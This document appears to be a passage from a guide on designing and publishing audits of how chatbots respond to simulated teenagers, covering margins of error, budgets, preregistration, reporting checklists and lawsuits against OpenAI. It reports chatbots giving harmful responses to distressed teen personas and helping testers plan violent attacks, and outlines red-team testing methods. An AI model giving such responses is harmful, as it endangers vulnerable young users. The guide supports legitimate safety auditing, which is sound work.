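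The auditor should check the margins of error before accusing anyone. The margin for the rotating prompts is about 12 points, because the calculation combines four rates that each have their own error. If responses to the same prompt are as alike as they were in *Fake Friend*, the margin for the core prompts is only about 6 points, because most of the variation between prompts cancels out. So the improvement on the core is probably real, but the product might have improved almost as much on the rotating prompts. With 800 rotating prompts in each round, their margin would shrink to about 6 points, and the difference between the two parts would be hard to explain by chance.

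The subtraction is also valid only if a change in the test affects the product and the reference model about equally, which is more plausible if their rates are similar. A reference model that almost always refuses would score near zero in every round, however much the prompts or labels changed, so the auditor should choose one with a rate nearer the middle. Using two reference models is better, because if their rates move in opposite directions, the auditor can see that neither is reliable for correcting the product's rate.

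A reference model works less well for audits about current events because its training data doesn't cover claims that first appeared later. Its answers would get worse from year to year even if the questions were no harder. Giving it web search would make its answers depend on the changing news, which is the effect the auditor is trying to separate out. An auditor like NewsGuard could instead record each claim's age on the test date and the number of fact checks available, then compare claims of similar age and coverage across rounds.

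## Writing the audit plan and publishing the result

A charity with about $30,000 a year can afford to compare a few chatbots and repeat the comparison six months later. It should start from the claim it wants to make, because the claim determines what it has to pay for.

### A plan for four products

Suppose the charity wants to state how often each of four chatbots responded harmfully to messages from a 13-year-old's account that revealed distress, and which chatbots did worse. The claim covers only the prompts the charity sent in one week.

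The charity picks four chatbots that let teenagers register, and opens five accounts on each with default settings. It writes 200 sensitive prompts, half of which are kept secret and reused in every round, while the other half are new each round. It also writes 50 ordinary prompts to detect needless refusals. A tester sends every prompt to every chatbot once, in the app, in a new chat, then sends 50 of the sensitive prompts again to see how consistent the responses are. This produces 300 responses per chatbot and 1,200 in all. *Fake Friend*'s API test also produced 1,200 responses, but from 60 prompts instead of 250. Running the same prompts through a reference model adds 300 responses.

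Other audits offer precedents for these choices. Wang and colleagues rotated their trials among three to five accounts per company. Encarnación and colleagues collected all their responses within a week. They calculated that they needed at least 197 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, roughly that between 30% and 40%.

If about 30% of responses to the sensitive prompts are harmful, the charity can expect roughly these margins of error:

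| Result | Margin |
|---|---|
| One chatbot's rate | 6 points |
| Difference between two chatbots chosen in advance | 6 to 8 points |
| Difference between any two of the four | 8 to 10 points |
| Change since the last round, core prompts | 9 points |
| Change since the last round, new prompts | 18 points |

The last two rows account for subtracting the reference model's change. They show that with two rounds the charity can detect only a large improvement, so it shouldn't promise donors a precise trend.

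The next table estimates the working hours. It assumes two minutes to collect a response, two minutes for each of two people to label it, and four minutes to settle each disagreement, with disagreements on one response in ten.

| Work | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, prompts and labelling guide | 80 | 30 |
| Collecting 1,200 responses in the apps | 40 | 40 |
| Running the reference model | 8 | 4 |
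| Practice labelling | 12 | 8 |
| Labelling, including 100 old responses in round two | 100 | 107 |
| Settling disagreements | 10 | 11 |
| Analysis, companies' replies and publication | 70 | 50 |
| Total hours | 320 | 250 |

At $40 an hour, the staff cost $12,800 for the first round and $10,000 for the second. A clinician who reviews the prompts and labels a sample might add $3,000 and $1,500, and accounts, computing and legal advice might add $3,000 and $1,000. The total is about $19,000 for the first round and $12,500 for the second. All these prices and times are assumptions, and a pilot with 20 prompts would quickly test whether two minutes is realistic.

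A judge model would save less work than it seems to. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 software-scored answers and agreed with 98.7% of the scores, but the software mostly had to read off a choice or a number, which is easier than judging harm. The charity would also have to check the judge separately on each of the four chatbots.

### What to cut when money is short

Postponing the second round saves the most money. If the charity keeps its responses and the reference model, it can still run that round once it has the money. The other cuts are listed in the order the charity should make them, with the saving per round if the rest of the plan stays the same.

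| Cut | Saving | What the charity can no longer claim |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the second round | $12,500 | That a product has improved or got worse |
| Send no prompt twice | $900 | That a chatbot responds consistently to the same message |
| Test two chatbots instead of four | $2,400 | Anything about the other two |
| Have the second person label only 300 random responses | $1,600 | That two people checked every label |
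| Halve the sensitive prompts | $1,900 | That chatbots less than about 10 points apart differ |
| Use the API instead of the apps | $1,500 | That teenagers using the app would get these responses |

Testing through the app is the last thing to cut, because switching to the API saves little and the claim would no longer be about the app. If the charity can afford to test only one chatbot with 100 prompts, it can still publish a rate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points and document individual failures.

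### What to fix in writing before testing

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study by filing a dated plan before they collect data. A registry such as the Open Science Framework can keep the plan private for a time, so that the companies don't have to know about the test. The charity may still change its plan if it reports each change and the reason for it.

The plan needs a stopping rule because results fluctuate as they come in. Suppose an auditor compares two equally safe chatbots after every 50 prompts and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant. By the 200th prompt, the chance of a false finding has risen from 5% to about 13%. The charity should therefore finish all 200 prompts whatever the early results look like.

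The audit plan should also name one main outcome, so that the auditor can't later pick the figure that suits the story. *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work, Seeks Over $2 Billion* (Megaw, 2026) breaks down ChatGPT's responses to the 201 prompts for which the Youth AI Safety Institute expected a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave some crisis or medical resource in 74% of responses, named a specific professional in 58%, and encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in 94%. It named no crisis hotline in 77%. OpenAI could accurately quote the 94%, and a campaigner could just as accurately quote the 77%.

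A pass mark is useful for the same reason. The Youth AI Safety Institute applies a 95% threshold to five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. The charity could set a similar threshold, but only before it sees any results.

Rules on which responses to exclude prevent less obvious distortions. Encarnación and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures and reported them separately. That suits a test of knowledge but would be a mistake in a harm audit. If 40 of 200 responses are harmful and another 40 are refusals, leaving out the refusals raises the harm rate from 20% to 25%. The charity could exclude only blank replies and failed connections, resend those prompts once, and publish the number of exclusions.

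Finally, the charity should commit to publishing reassuring results. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is 30% and an auditor with 200 prompts publishes only the rounds that reach 33% or more. The auditor would publish about one round in five, and those rounds would average about 35%, even though each was conducted honestly. The commitment should also cover good results within an alarming audit. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers, but reported that the chatbot had kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

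### What each side gains, and what each side knows

*Fake Friend* invites readers who appreciate it to donate to CCDH. Alarming results bring a campaign group press coverage and political attention, while a finding that ChatGPT had handled most prompts well would have brought little of either. OpenAI gains from describing the same results as artificial or out of date, especially now that states are suing it. These incentives are good reasons to check both sides' methods, but they don't make either side wrong.

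Each side also has evidence that the other lacks. OpenAI can see how often users raise self-harm, which model replied and whether an alert went out. CCDH has transcripts of failures that OpenAI's monitoring may have missed, and it can publish them.

Part of the dispute is about what failure rate is acceptable, which no test can settle. CCDH wrote of its latest results that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once", according to Newsroom America. By that standard, a single harmful response is enough to fail the product, and the 41% figure adds nothing. OpenAI's reply to eight state lawsuits in October said that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which could excuse almost any rate. Before the test, an auditor could ask each company what rate it would consider a failure, and publish the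 answer or refusal.

The charity should also send the companies its method in advance, without the prompts, account names or dates. An objection like OpenAI's about the three-hour delay on parental alerts is much more useful before testing than after. After testing, the companies should have perhaps ten working days to reply to the results, and the charity should print their replies in full. Journalists can provide another check. The Associated Press, O'Brien and Ortutay's news agency, reviewed more than three hours of CCDH's test conversations, so its readers did not have to rely on the extracts CCDH chose.

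### A reporting checklist

Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline, READUS-PV, to curb misleading claims in disproportionality studies. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, the guideline has 14 items for the article and four for the abstract, and it covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one.

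A checklist for chatbot audits could have the same form, with the four extra items applying to the press release, since that is what most people will read.

| | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The claim tested |
| 2 | Who paid, and any ties to or disputes with the companies |
| 3 | Where to find the dated plan, and every departure from it |
| 4 | Products, displayed model names, interface, country and dates |
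| 5 | Account ages, subscriptions and settings, including memory and web search |
| 6 | Where the prompts came from, and how many were ordinary, sensitive and adversarial |
| 7 | Attempts per prompt, length of conversations and rules for follow-ups |
| 8 | Exclusions, with numbers and reasons |
| 9 | The definition of harm and the severity grades |
| 10 | Who labelled the responses, what they knew about the products, and how often they agreed |
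| 11 | The two numbers behind every percentage |
| 12 | Margins of error that allow for repeated prompts |
| 13 | Results by subject and prompt type, including needless refusals and safeguards that worked |
| 14 | The reference model's results, and changes since the last round |
| Press release 1 | Whether each percentage counts responses, prompts or conversations |
| Press release 2 | That researchers played the users |
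| Press release 3 | Which version they tested, and when |
| Press release 4 | That the rate does not show how often real users get harmful responses |

Item 11 would expose unsuitable denominators. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the alerts look extremely rare, but one alert might properly cover an hour of messages. The number of conversations that warranted an alert would be a better denominator than the number of prompts.

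Some journalists already follow the spirit of the press-release items. Megaw notes under a chart of the 201 responses that the "results do not describe all ChatGPT conversations". TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 test of OpenAI's earlier parental controls and adds that the test "does not establish how the current product performs".

Nobody knows how much a checklist would help. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that READUS-PV's value in reducing false alarms is still speculative, and suggests testing it on published studies. Researchers could test a checklist for chatbot audits the same way, by scoring past audits against it and checking whether the more completely reported ones replicate better. Full reporting also can't make up for a badly chosen set of prompts, although it makes the bad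 choice easier to see.

### How much of the prompt set to publish

The charity should publish the 100 new prompts after each round and keep the 100 core prompts secret, because a company may fix only the answers to prompts it can read. If a new prompt is dangerous to repeat, the charity should describe its subject instead of publishing it.

For each prompt in the core, the auditor can publish a number, a subject and the label of every response, but not the wording. Outsiders could then recalculate the margins and run paired comparisons, which CCDH's published totals don't allow. Two independent reviewers could read the core under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it resembles the published half.

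Keeping the core prompts secret can leave users at risk if one of them reveals something severe, such as detailed help with suicide. The charity should then give the company the transcript at once and retire that prompt, because protecting users matters more than an unbroken series. It can also resend the published prompts in the next round to check whether the company has fixed only those.

### Two headlines rewritten

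Newsroom America headed its item on CCDH's November 2026 report "OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds". But the promises include parental notifications, which no percentage of responses can measure, so a supportable headline would be:

*Campaigners label 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful*

Engadget's headline on *Killer Apps* was "Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds". CCDH and CNN chose ten popular chatbots, which can't represent all chatbots, and the "users" were researchers. "Will help" also hides the fact that the same chatbot sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. The data support this:

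*Eight of ten chatbots usually helped testers posing as boys planning attacks*

Both new headlines are still alarming, and they are harder for a company to dismiss because they include only what the test measured.

### What a court or regulator can take from a test

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026, seeking at least $2.035 billion. The state accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. Megaw reports that the complaint cites Common Sense Media's tests of age detection and parental alerts, and CCDH says its *Fake Friend* research is helping the case.

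Tests are most useful for the charge of misrepresentation, which doesn't depend on usage figures. An audit can also help establish what a company knew. OpenAI commented on *Fake Friend* in August 2025 after viewing the report, so the company can hardly argue that it first heard of such failures from Oregon.

To prove damages, however, the state needs evidence about actual Oregonians and their costs. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in Oregon, but multiplying that number by 41% or 53% would not give the number of people harmed. The state may get some of the evidence it needs from OpenAI, since each side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant records from the other. Those records could include the usage figures that outside auditors lack.

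Oregon also wants the court to order stronger safeguards, and a test could then measure compliance. For example, the court could require ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource in 95% of responses to new prompts that independent clinicians write every quarter.

States sometimes describe tests more broadly than the evidence allows. Duncan (2026) writes for Oregon's justice department, in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, that multiple studies have shown ChatGPT "exposes children to harmful messages", but the children in tests like CCDH's were invented.

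The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, has clearer examples. It describes what CCDH found in "a typical conversation with ChatGPT", but the news report it cites described conversations with researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. It also states that around 45% of all inquiries about world events put to chatbots produce errors. In the EBU and BBC study, around 45% of four assistants' answers had a significant issue of some kind, and only 20% of ChatGPT's answers had a significant problem with accuracy. OpenAI's lawyers could use such mistakes to cast doubt on the complaint's sounder evidence.

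An auditor whose work may reach a court should keep every response, label and version of the plan, because US judges can exclude expert evidence that lacks a reliable method and the other side will look for gaps.

A regulator needs less evidence to open an inquiry than a court needs to award damages. CCDH used its October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o to urge EU regulators to intervene, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). The published totals don't establish that GPT-5 was worse, but a regulator can reasonably treat them as a reason to ask OpenAI for both models' failure rates in real conversations.

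### Protecting testers and sharing what they find

An adult auditor who registers as a 13-year-old, or uses software to operate an app automatically, may break the company's terms. The company could close the accounts or sue. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover tests for harmful outputs such as dangerous diet advice, which isn't obviously a security flaw.

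*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. Companies mainly worry that people seeking harmful material will pose as researchers. Universities or non-profits could vouch for genuine researchers, which would also stop a company from protecting only its friendlier critics. A voluntary promise is still weak, because a company could withdraw it after an embarrassing audit. A law would be harder to withdraw, but legislators would have to define good faith in a way that excludes misuse and still covers campaign groups.

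Testers also need somewhere to send their findings. CCDH said its 20 reports to OpenAI received one reply in two weeks, and an auditor who finds the same failure in eight chatbots currently has to contact each company separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected. The centre could also publish how long each company took to respond.

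Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. For a chatbot audit, only the dangerous details need to wait. The charity can immediately publish how often the chatbot failed and on which subjects, so that parents don't spend three months relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.
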